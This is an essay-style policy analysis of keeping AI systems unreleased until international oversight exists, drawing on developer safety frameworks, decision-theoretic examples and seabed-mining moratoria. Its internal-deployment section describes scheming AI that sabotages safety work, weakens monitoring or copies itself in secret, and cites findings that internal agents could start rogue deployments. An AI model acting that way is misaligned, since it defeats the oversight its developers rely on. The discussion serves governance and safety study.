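# Withholding AI systems from release until international oversight exists

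## What a default non-deployment policy is

A default non-deployment policy is a rule that keeps an AI system unreleased until a stated condition holds. Whoever wants to release the system must show that the condition holds, and the system stays unreleased even if nobody has shown that release would do harm. Under the international version, an AI system that its developer cannot release safely stays unreleased until an adequate international oversight framework is in force. Such a framework is an arrangement between states that sets rules for advanced AI and checks that the parties follow them.

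Suppose a company finishes training a language model, and its testers find that the model can coach a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. The engineers train it to refuse such requests and add a filter, but the testers get past both in a few days. Nobody at the company has a better idea, and research on the problem might take six months or ten years. A default non-deployment policy determines what happens to the model in the meantime.

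If a company has no rule for whether to release a model, the decision will depend on who argues best in the weeks before the planned launch, when customers are waiting and a rival is close behind. A default sets the answer beforehand. It matters most when the evidence is poor, because it determines what happens while people still disagree. A presumption of release lets the company deploy the model during that time, while a presumption of non-deployment holds it back until a condition, called the exit condition, is met. Non-deployment policies differ mainly in their exit conditions.

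### Deployment inside and outside the developer

"Release" can mean several things. External deployment is making a system available to anyone outside the developer. It may be general, to the public or any paying customer, or restricted, to users the developer has chosen. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the system, including in AI research. The glossary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses nearly the same terms and has a separate entry for "high-risk internal deployments", in which employees use a model for work such as automating machine-learning research or building the company's security systems. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, then practical use by employees, then access for outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next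 stage.

A hold can block one kind of deployment and allow others. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. A company could truthfully announce that it was keeping a model from the public while fifty chosen firms were using it and its own researchers were building the successor with it. Default non-deployment, in its plain sense, covers both general and restricted external deployment, but includes internal use only if the policy's writers add it. It is also narrower than a pause on development, since the company may keep training models it will not release.

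### How a safety framework works

The AI industry already has rules for holding dangerous models back. Since September 2023, developers have been publishing safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different capabilities require. The frameworks follow the logic of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and where necessary the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

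The primer's worked example starts from a tripwire, which is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with that ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It may store the model only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Part of the appeal was political. People who expected such capabilities within a year or two and people who thought they would never arrive could support the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model nears the tripwire.

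It is hard to find out whether a model is near the threshold of enabling novices to make and release a weapon. The decisive experiment would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run it. Testers can set laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, but these are slow and expensive, so in 2024 they mostly asked the model questions that were easier than the real job. A model that does badly on those questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be one, so the developer needs a default assumption about what the model can do in doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

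The if-then idea became an industry pledge in May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

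Read by itself, the last promise is a default non-deployment rule. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. According to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is party. This clause applies only where such agreements exist, and it does not require a company to delay release until there is one.

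By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. METR, a research group that tests AI models, first proposed policies of this sort. Several of the frameworks have changed since. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version is a good example of how the parts of a framework work.

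The company identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and the capabilities it would need to do so, which it calls critical capability levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level when it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Before a new frontier model is first released outside the company, testers normally run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to the level, using a slightly lower alert threshold to give some notice. If the model has reached the level, engineers add safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks on users, and then try to break them. The company also prepares a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.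 An internal governance body reviews the evidence and must approve the model before it is released.

For misuse risks, Google DeepMind's judgment of what is "acceptable" takes into account, among other things, what others have already released. If a rival's public model is as capable and has few safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning about marginal harm is sound, but it means that another developer's release can end a hold without any improvement in the safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind does not list this consideration for the safeguards on models that speed up AI research. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited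 external accountability.

Legislators and regulators have begun to ask for frameworks, but they still mostly leave developers to judge their own models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, measured against risk tiers that the companies define themselves. In the passages that METR reproduces, neither text requires government approval before a release.

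### What can end a hold

In all these frameworks, a hold ends when the developer's own safeguards or test results are good enough. Microsoft says it will pause until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", and Amazon says it will not deploy until it has found and applied further safeguards. In the policy that METR examined, xAI accepts a system for deployment if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and gives dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". Its older Preparedness Framework contains a similar rule, though the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. When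 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, it said it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

A national authority could decide instead, as happens with medicines in most countries, where a new drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it. Developers' published policies show little sign of such a rule for frontier AI. A July 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, mentioned in passing that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 after official authorities approved it. This is thin evidence, and it does not show that OpenAI needed the approval to release the model.

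Under an international exit condition, the hold lasts until states have brought an oversight framework into force and the system has met the framework's standard for release. Under the other two conditions, a developer can end the hold by improving its safeguards and declaring them sufficient, or by getting a regulator's approval. No single company or government can bring an agreement between states into force, so a developer would find it much harder to end the hold through persuasion alone, but also much harder to end it when release is justified.

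No developer appears to have adopted a default non-deployment policy, though a smaller company's charter or founding statement might contain such a clause. METR's comparison includes nine policies with conditions for halting deployment, and none makes an international framework the condition. Neither do the Seoul commitments or the deployment rules that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2026. The nearest thing among the large developers is a recommendation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and that countries harmonise their rules, but the company says it cannot commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry. In a step in the same direction, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe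 AI risks*. Shared thresholds would define when a model counts as dangerous, but would not by themselves give anyone the means to check a developer in another country or the power to stop it.

### Why some risks might need an international condition

For many risks, it would be absurd to withhold a system until international oversight exists. If a customer-service model gives bad refund advice, the company can fix it and a national consumer agency can impose a fine. The case for waiting for states to set up international oversight depends on features that only some systems have.

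The plainest reason for making oversight international is that the harm may cross borders. A pathogen built with a model's help would spread beyond the country whose regulator had approved the model, and a cyberattack can start on one continent and do its damage on another. A national authority answers to its own public, so it may weigh jobs and tax revenue at home against a risk that falls largely on people abroad, who had no part in the decision and cannot appeal it.

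A national rule binds only the developers within that nation's reach, so rivals in other countries can carry on. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others go forward without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer of comparable models adopts them. A developer may conclude from this that it should not bind itself more tightly than its competitors are bound. Supporters of default non-deployment conclude instead that a rule binding those competitors must come before release.

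The last feature is that some releases cannot be undone. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, though it cannot take back a weapon design that the model has already given someone. Once the weights are published or stolen, the developer can no longer switch off every copy. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that anyone with a copy may be able to undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. A court order in one country also does not reach a server in another. Weights can be stolen before any release, so withholding a model deals with only part of this danger. Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 4", on a scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting weights, for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google DeepMind team improving AI capabilities. It adds that the whole field must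 take this on.

These features vary even among severe risks. On cyberattack, Google DeepMind argues that automated defence and social adaptation could follow if somebody stole a capable model, so the most costly security measures are probably not warranted. If that is right, a dangerous hacking model might become safe to release once defenders had caught up, even without a treaty. Waiting is less likely to work for a model that lets a small group make a new pandemic agent, because vaccines and hospitals adapt slowly. How many systems belong in an international hold depends largely on how fast the rest of the world can adapt to what they can do.

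## The argument for withholding by default, and the objections

Supporters of withholding AI systems by default argue that release is hard to reverse, that the harm from a bad release falls largely on people who never agreed to the risk, and that the developer, who decides whether to release, gains from going ahead. They conclude that the developer should bear the burden of proof.

Irreversibility matters because a developer can release a wrongly withheld safe model after a month's delay, but may never be able to undo the release of a dangerous one.

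A comparison with medicine illustrates the point about consent. A surgeon may offer a patient a dangerous operation because the patient can refuse it, but someone in Lima who dies of a pathogen designed with a Californian company's model had no chance to refuse the risk. Many people would apparently refuse if asked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, so the poll is only indirect evidence about the release of less capable systems.

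A developer collects the revenue from a release, but bankruptcy limits its losses because it cannot pay more compensation than it owns. It also has the model, the test results and the usage logs, so it can produce evidence of safety far more easily than an outsider can produce evidence of danger.

These arguments don't establish how much proof is enough, and no useful system is free of risk. They also don't justify an international condition on their own. A developer could carry the burden of proof before a national regulator, so supporters of a treaty condition also need the arguments about cross-border harm and foreign rivals.

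### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts of the argument depend on one another. A system would bring a benefit of b = 1 a year over the next ten years. A catastrophe would do harm of L = 200 in the same units. The probability of a catastrophe is p = 0.10 if the developer releases the system without oversight and q = 0.01 if it releases the system with oversight, which takes t = 3 years to arrive.

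Releasing now brings benefits of 10 and an expected loss of 0.10 × 200 = 20, so it is worth −10. Waiting gives up three years of benefits, which leaves 7, and cuts the expected loss to 2, so it is worth 5. In general, waiting is better when the expected harm that oversight prevents, (p − q)L, exceeds the benefit lost during the wait, bt. Here the harm prevented is 18 and the benefit lost is 3.

The same numbers can be used to quantify the burden of proof. Suppose the developer can't tell whether its system is the dangerous kind or a harmless kind, for which the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 with or without oversight. Releasing a harmless system now is worth 8, so withholding it by mistake loses 3. Releasing a dangerous one by mistake loses 15. The developer should therefore release now only if it is more than 83% sure (15/18) that its system is harmless. This threshold would be higher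 if the catastrophe were worse, and lower if the wait for oversight were longer.

Now suppose that rivals will release similar systems whatever this developer does. Most of the danger is then present anyway, so the developer's own release adds only 0.01 to the probability of catastrophe, or 0.001 with oversight. Releasing now is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and waiting is worth 7 − 0.2 = 6.8.

| | Release now | Wait three years for oversight | Never release |
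|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hold back too | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Rivals release anyway | 8 | 6.8 | 0 |

The answer has reversed, although the world is no safer. In the second row the developer counts only its own small addition to the risk, but still counts a full benefit of 1 a year. That is right for its shareholders, who receive the revenue, but it may be wrong for the public, because rivals with similar systems supply most of the benefit as well as most of the danger. If this developer's system adds only 0.1 a year to what rivals already provide, release now is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0.5, so waiting is again the better choice. Rivals' behaviour therefore defeats the case for waiting only if the developer offers something they don't, or if it treats its own revenue as the benefit. A rule that made every developer wait would restore the situation in the first row, which is a large part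 of the reason for wanting an exit condition that covers all of them.

If oversight never arrives, holding the system is worth 0, which is better than releasing it now in the first row (−10) but worse in the second (8). Moderately dangerous systems are harder to decide on because the choice depends as much on a forecast about diplomacy as on the safety tests. With p = 0.03 and no rivals, releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5, so waiting is better if oversight is certain to come in three years. If it might never come, waiting is worth 5 multiplied by the probability that it does, and releasing now is better once that probability drops below 80%.

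### The unilateralist's curse

The example treats the probability of catastrophe as a known number, but real developers have to estimate it, and they disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this disagreement biases the outcome towards action even if everyone means well. When any one of several agents can take a step that affects them all, the most optimistic agent decides for the rest. Suppose five developers each have a system that would do net harm if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%.

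In the paper's general model, each agent's estimate of the step's value is the true value, V, plus a random error with cumulative distribution function F. If V is negative, one agent wrongly thinks it is positive with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a lone agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time, and at least one agent in a group of four makes it about half the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or optimistic on average. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 because he believed a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not.

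Bostrom and colleagues borrow a remedy from auction theory. A sensible bidder asks what the prize is worth if everyone else bid less, and a developer should ask what release is worth if everyone else with the same choice has held back. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone can go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision. It is simpler for the agents to keep their opinions but leave the decision to a vote or an institution. National law does not solve the problem when the effects are international, because the nation with the most favourable estimate then becomes the unilateralist. This is the most direct theoretical support for withholding systems until international oversight exists.

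The 41% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and if they made all the same mistakes the figure would stay at 10%. But developers also profit from one of the answers, which would push the figure up, and experiments on biased judgement suggest that such an interest affects even people who try to be fair.

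Another objection is that, historically, people who defied their peers often did good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* itself concedes this, and *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the concession. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independent action did them good. They doubt that modern science is still so deferential, since it rewards originality and being first. AI companies also have much to gain from being first, so it's hard to see what excess caution the curse would correct in their case.

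### Lost benefits

Withholding a system also harms the people it would have helped, and they did not consent. Bostrom (2026) presents nearly the strongest form of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and an illness that will be fatal without it.

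In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it. The second figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch kills everybody with probability x, launching raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

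In more elaborate versions, safety research lowers the risk over time, and the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This pause delays release, so his paper is a weaker objection to default non-deployment than to a halt in development. But the pause is short, and he warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good.

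These results count only the interests of people alive now. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out the usual opposing argument. It says that delay gives time for regulation and technical work, which lowers the chance of human extinction or disempowerment, and that this outweighs the harm to the present generation from later cures. A comment under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not argue that the narrower stance is correct, only that it could be part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

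The surgery comparison leaves out consent. The heart patient chooses for himself, while a developer that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would have preferred their remaining 40 years to the gamble. Their objection holds even if the launch would raise life expectancy on average.

For an ordinary frontier model, the loss from withholding is also much smaller than in Bostrom's calculation. Holding back one dangerous model leaves older and safer ones in use, so the yearly loss b is only the benefit the new model would have added. That benefit might still be large in drug discovery, and a good policy would take it into account. A restricted release to medical researchers could recover some of it, if the policy allowed one.

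How much a hold achieves depends on what researchers learn while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the stock of safety knowledge, S, with the equation dS/dt = σ(F)y(s) − d(dF/dt)S. The first term is new knowledge from devoting a share s of effort to safety. Its yield, σ, may rise with AI capability, F, because stronger models can make the research more productive. The second term is the loss of old knowledge as capability advances. If d = ln 2, half of existing knowledge survives each unit gain in capability. A rising yield and better retention of new knowledge favour a later pause, but a later pause gives no protection against hazards that arise before it. The paper considers a pause in development, which makes the second term zero because capability stops advancing. Under a rule that blocks only release, development continues, and some of what researchers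 learn about the withheld model goes out of date as they build its successor.

### A hold that never ends

States might take decades to agree on a framework, or might never agree. If they never do, a policy of withholding AI systems until oversight exists would become a permanent ban, even if its supporters intended only a delay.

The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because it also works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when an initiative needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic party decides, as when a treaty requires ratification by all signatories. If a good framework needs approval from five particular states, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it fails 41% of the time. That figure excludes states that reject it for advantage, for instance to keep a foreign company's best model off the market while talks continue.

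Supporters can reply that pauses have sometimes ended quickly when the conditions for ending them were stated in advance. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming. But they belonged to one profession, mostly in one country, and could end the moratorium themselves, which a developer waiting for a treaty could not do.

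Drafters could make the exit condition easier to meet. A framework might take effect once a majority of the relevant states had joined, so that no single state could block it, though it would then bind fewer rivals. A policy could also require an independent review after a fixed period and let the reviewers accept a strong national regime in place of international oversight. Each change shortens the expected wait but moves the policy closer to the arrangements it was meant to replace, in which a developer or its home government decides. In the worked example, with no rivals, an endless hold is still better than release for a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not for one with a 3% chance. The case for an easier exit is therefore strongest for systems in that middle range.

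### Rivals and theft

The objection about rival states resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Critics quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accept that all states might be better off with a mutual moratorium on superintelligence, but argue that each would have an incentive to defect. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025.

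This is a good argument against withholding unilaterally. It is weaker against a promise to withhold as long as others do, because a state that makes this promise loses little if the others refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* itself argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. A government that expects to suffer in the catastrophe has a selfish reason to stop if it believes the others will stop too. To believe this, it needs ways to verify that they are keeping their word. A company cannot arrange verification by itself, so a developer that adopts the default before any agreement exists may lose ground to rivals while reducing the risk only slightly. It might still set a precedent or help persuade its government to negotiate, but those gains are speculative.

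Withholding a model also does not prevent its theft. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites Meta's LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked in 2023 after the company had shared them with researchers. The think tank wants governments to decide before training begins which systems are too risky to build. If theft is likely, that is a serious rival to default non-deployment, because any trained model can be stolen, even if it is never released.

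The risk that a model will be stolen is an argument for better security and for a restricted release to defenders, who may well need early access to prepare. It is not a reason to release the model to everyone, because a theft gives it to one group of criminals or one foreign government, while publishing the weights gives it to all of them.

### Internal deployment and concentrated power

A ban on release does not stop a developer from using the model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems in their own work before anyone outside sees them. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

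A model can be more dangerous inside the company that built it than outside. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company has weaker commercial reasons to perfect safeguards for its staff than for its customers. An internal system might also be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs. Stix and colleagues present much of this as conjecture, because in 2025 there was little public evidence of what companies let their internal systems do.

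They worry most about a system that does AI research while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, which they call scheming. It could sabotage safety work, weaken monitoring or make hidden copies of itself. Automated research would make this harder to catch because people would have less and less time to check each system. In their illustration, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and an AI researcher raises this to nine times. A year's progress then takes six months (9^0.5 = 3), and each improved system can start work on the next.

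Another objection is that withholding a system concentrates power in its developer, even if the system does exactly what its users want. If nobody outside the company may use the most capable model, the developer alone has its help in business, politics and cyber operations. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access and gradually turn the system to their own ends. This might take fewer accomplices and leave less of a paper trail than ordinary corporate abuse. Outsiders might not even learn that the company had sharply improved its AI, because better software doesn't require a visible new data centre.

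The paper also predicted that companies might voluntarily stop selling their best systems, to keep them from competitors and use them for research. A ban on release would produce the same situation. The developer would have more computing power free for internal work but less revenue to pay for it, so the effect on its pace of development is uncertain.

Evidence from 2026 makes part of this less speculative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity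 to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. Later that year, OpenAI had several incidents with unreleased models.

METR acknowledged that any company in the exercise could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also acknowledged that the evaluators sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their main assessment. Evaluators in this kind of arrangement can find problems, but they cannot require a company to stop using a model.

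Existing and proposed laws cover the internal use of AI systems unevenly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European Union's rules, the laws of California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress. Under the federal bill, enforcement begins only when a developer releases a system, so a company that kept its best model to itself would escape enforcement entirely. The two state laws do cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of its risks, but they leave key terms undefined and have no independent verification. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those developed and used solely for scientific research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that internal deployments can carry significant risks that get too little scrutiny.

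The natural reply is to extend the default to internal use, more or less strictly. Among the lighter proposals, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to report what tasks their internal models do, how long they run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Stix and colleagues would add tests for scheming before internal use begins, limits on which employees have access, a board to oversee internal deployment and emergency plans drawn up with governments. The strictest version would forbid high-risk internal uses, especially automated AI research, until the condition for release had been met.

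Even the strictest withholding policy needs an exception, because safety researchers have to run a model to find out why it is dangerous and whether they can fix it. A company could stretch that exception to cover work on the model's successor. Its customers couldn't tell, so someone would have to check from inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear facilities already have government inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data.

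## Seabed and Antarctic mining: two bans tied to a future international regime

In 1969, the UN General Assembly ruled out mining the deep seabed until an international regime for it existed, and in 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states did the same for Antarctica. Both regions lie beyond any country's accepted jurisdiction. The Antarctic ban has held so far. The seabed ban was never binding, and the United States may soon license a company to mine there.

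### The seabed moratorium of 1969

Metal-rich nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, and in the 1960s it looked as if companies might soon collect them. In Resolution 2574 D, the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime was established, states and persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of seabed resources beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. It also declared that "no claim to any part of that area or its resources shall be recognized". According to the preamble, exploitation should benefit mankind as a whole, with special attention to developing countries, and this required a regime with "appropriate international machinery". The Assembly set no deadline and named nobody to decide when such a regime existed.

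The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). Although it uses the word "bound", a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation. The American delegate, Christopher Phillips, pointed out before the committee vote two weeks earlier that it had no binding legal effect.

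The committee vote on the moratorium split developed and developing countries, as the Los Angeles law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) remarked when it sent colleagues the UN's summary of the meeting. The 27 countries that voted against included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Australia. Most of the 52 that voted in favour were developing countries, with Sweden a rare exception. The moratorium therefore lacked the support of the countries best able to mine the seabed, and most of its supporters had no means of mining.

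Several objectors reasonably complained that states had not agreed where national jurisdiction ended, so nobody could tell where the moratorium applied. The French delegate called the prohibition meaningless without known limits. A year later, the UN General Assembly (1970) acknowledged in a declaration of principles for the seabed that the precise limits were "yet to be determined".

Phillips predicted that the uncertainty would backfire. A state that wanted to mine could extend its claim to national jurisdiction to cover the site, and he warned of a race to grab the seabed. Canada, Norway and France had similar worries. Malta's delegate complained that the moratorium would penalise states that had not yet made such claims. Many states did extend their claims in the following decade, and the Law of the Sea Convention later accepted exclusive economic zones of 200 nautical miles. But it's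 hard to blame the moratorium, because fish and oil gave those states ample reason to extend their claims.

Phillips also objected to slowing the technology, since without better equipment nobody would ever exploit the seabed for anyone's benefit. He preferred to let work go ahead on the understanding that it would not prejudice the final boundary, and he wanted the eventual regime to protect investments companies had already made. That protection would have given companies a reason to start before the regime existed.

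### The Seabed Authority and the two-year rule

States took 13 years to agree on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect 12 years later, in 1994. The Convention created the International Seabed Authority to control seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction. An agreement reached in 1994 rewrote the mining provisions to meet American objections. The United States signed the agreement but has never ratified the Convention, so it attends the Authority's meetings as a non-voting observer. The Convention has 172 parties, including the European Union.

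For those parties, the Authority replaced the moratorium with a licensing system. It has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and one contractor has given up its contract, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by Alberts and Alegría for the environmental news site Mongabay. Companies with these contracts may survey the seabed and test equipment, but commercial mining requires a separate contract, and the Authority has not finished the mining code, the regulations for commercial mining.

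The 1994 agreement included a rule to keep the talks from continuing indefinitely. If a member state gives notice that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the Authority's governing Council has two years to complete the regulations. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must consider the application anyway and can approve it provisionally.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave notice in 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline fell in the summer of 2023. The Council still had no code at the end of its March 2025 session, when the Congressional Research Service (2025) reviewed the matter for the US Congress. Talks resumed that June and were still under way in October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*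 (2026).

The Council said that nobody should mine without regulations, which left it unclear what would happen if a company applied. Late in 2024 Nauru announced that its company would apply by the end of June 2025, but The Metals Company turned to the United States instead. No company has yet tested the Council's position, and Alberts and Alegría found that the Authority had never received an application for commercial mining. Nauru's notice put pressure on the negotiators but also hardened the opposition. By 2026, 46 countries had called for a halt or a slower approach, citing possible environmental damage, gaps in the science and the missing rules. They have not persuaded the rest to adopt a new moratorium, as the campaign group Greenpeace conceded in *Governments reject Trump’s deep sea mining power grab*, its account of one of the Authority's meetings.

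### The American licensing route

In 1980, Congress passed a U.S. licensing law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, as an interim measure while states negotiated the Convention. It became permanent by default when the United States did not ratify the Convention. The Act treats mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation. Under *30 U.S.C. § 1402*, the government regulates its own citizens and ships without claiming sovereignty over the seabed. Congress also wanted any later treaty to let American companies continue work they had already begun, according to *30 U.S.C. § 1441*. In 1969, Phillips had asked for much the same protection for early investors.

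The law had little effect for decades. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers it, issued four exploration licences in 1984, and two lapsed in the 1990s. As late as December 2024, the United States promised to keep working for a "stable, science-based, internationally recognized regulatory framework" at the Authority. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, partly to reduce dependence on China for critical metals. The Metals Company's new American subsidiary applied to NOAA soon afterwards, and at least half a dozen other companies followed.

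In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The Metals Company's subsidiary applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The site is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Part of the site overlaps areas where the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold contracts from the Authority.

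As of late November 2026, NOAA has not granted the permit. It expects to decide by mid-December only whether to certify the application, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a column on a conservative site that supports the project. Certification means that the company has shown it has the money, equipment and expertise for the work. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comment would follow. The company expects the permit by the end of March 2027, though NOAA would have to move quickly. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters report, could give the impression that a permit might come in December.

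NOAA has already certified a separate application from the same company, for exploration only. Two conservation groups sued over that decision in September 2026. Their lawyers say NOAA withheld documents that the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A court could delay the project on those grounds, but the case concerns American procedure, so a win would not establish that the United States must wait for the Authority.

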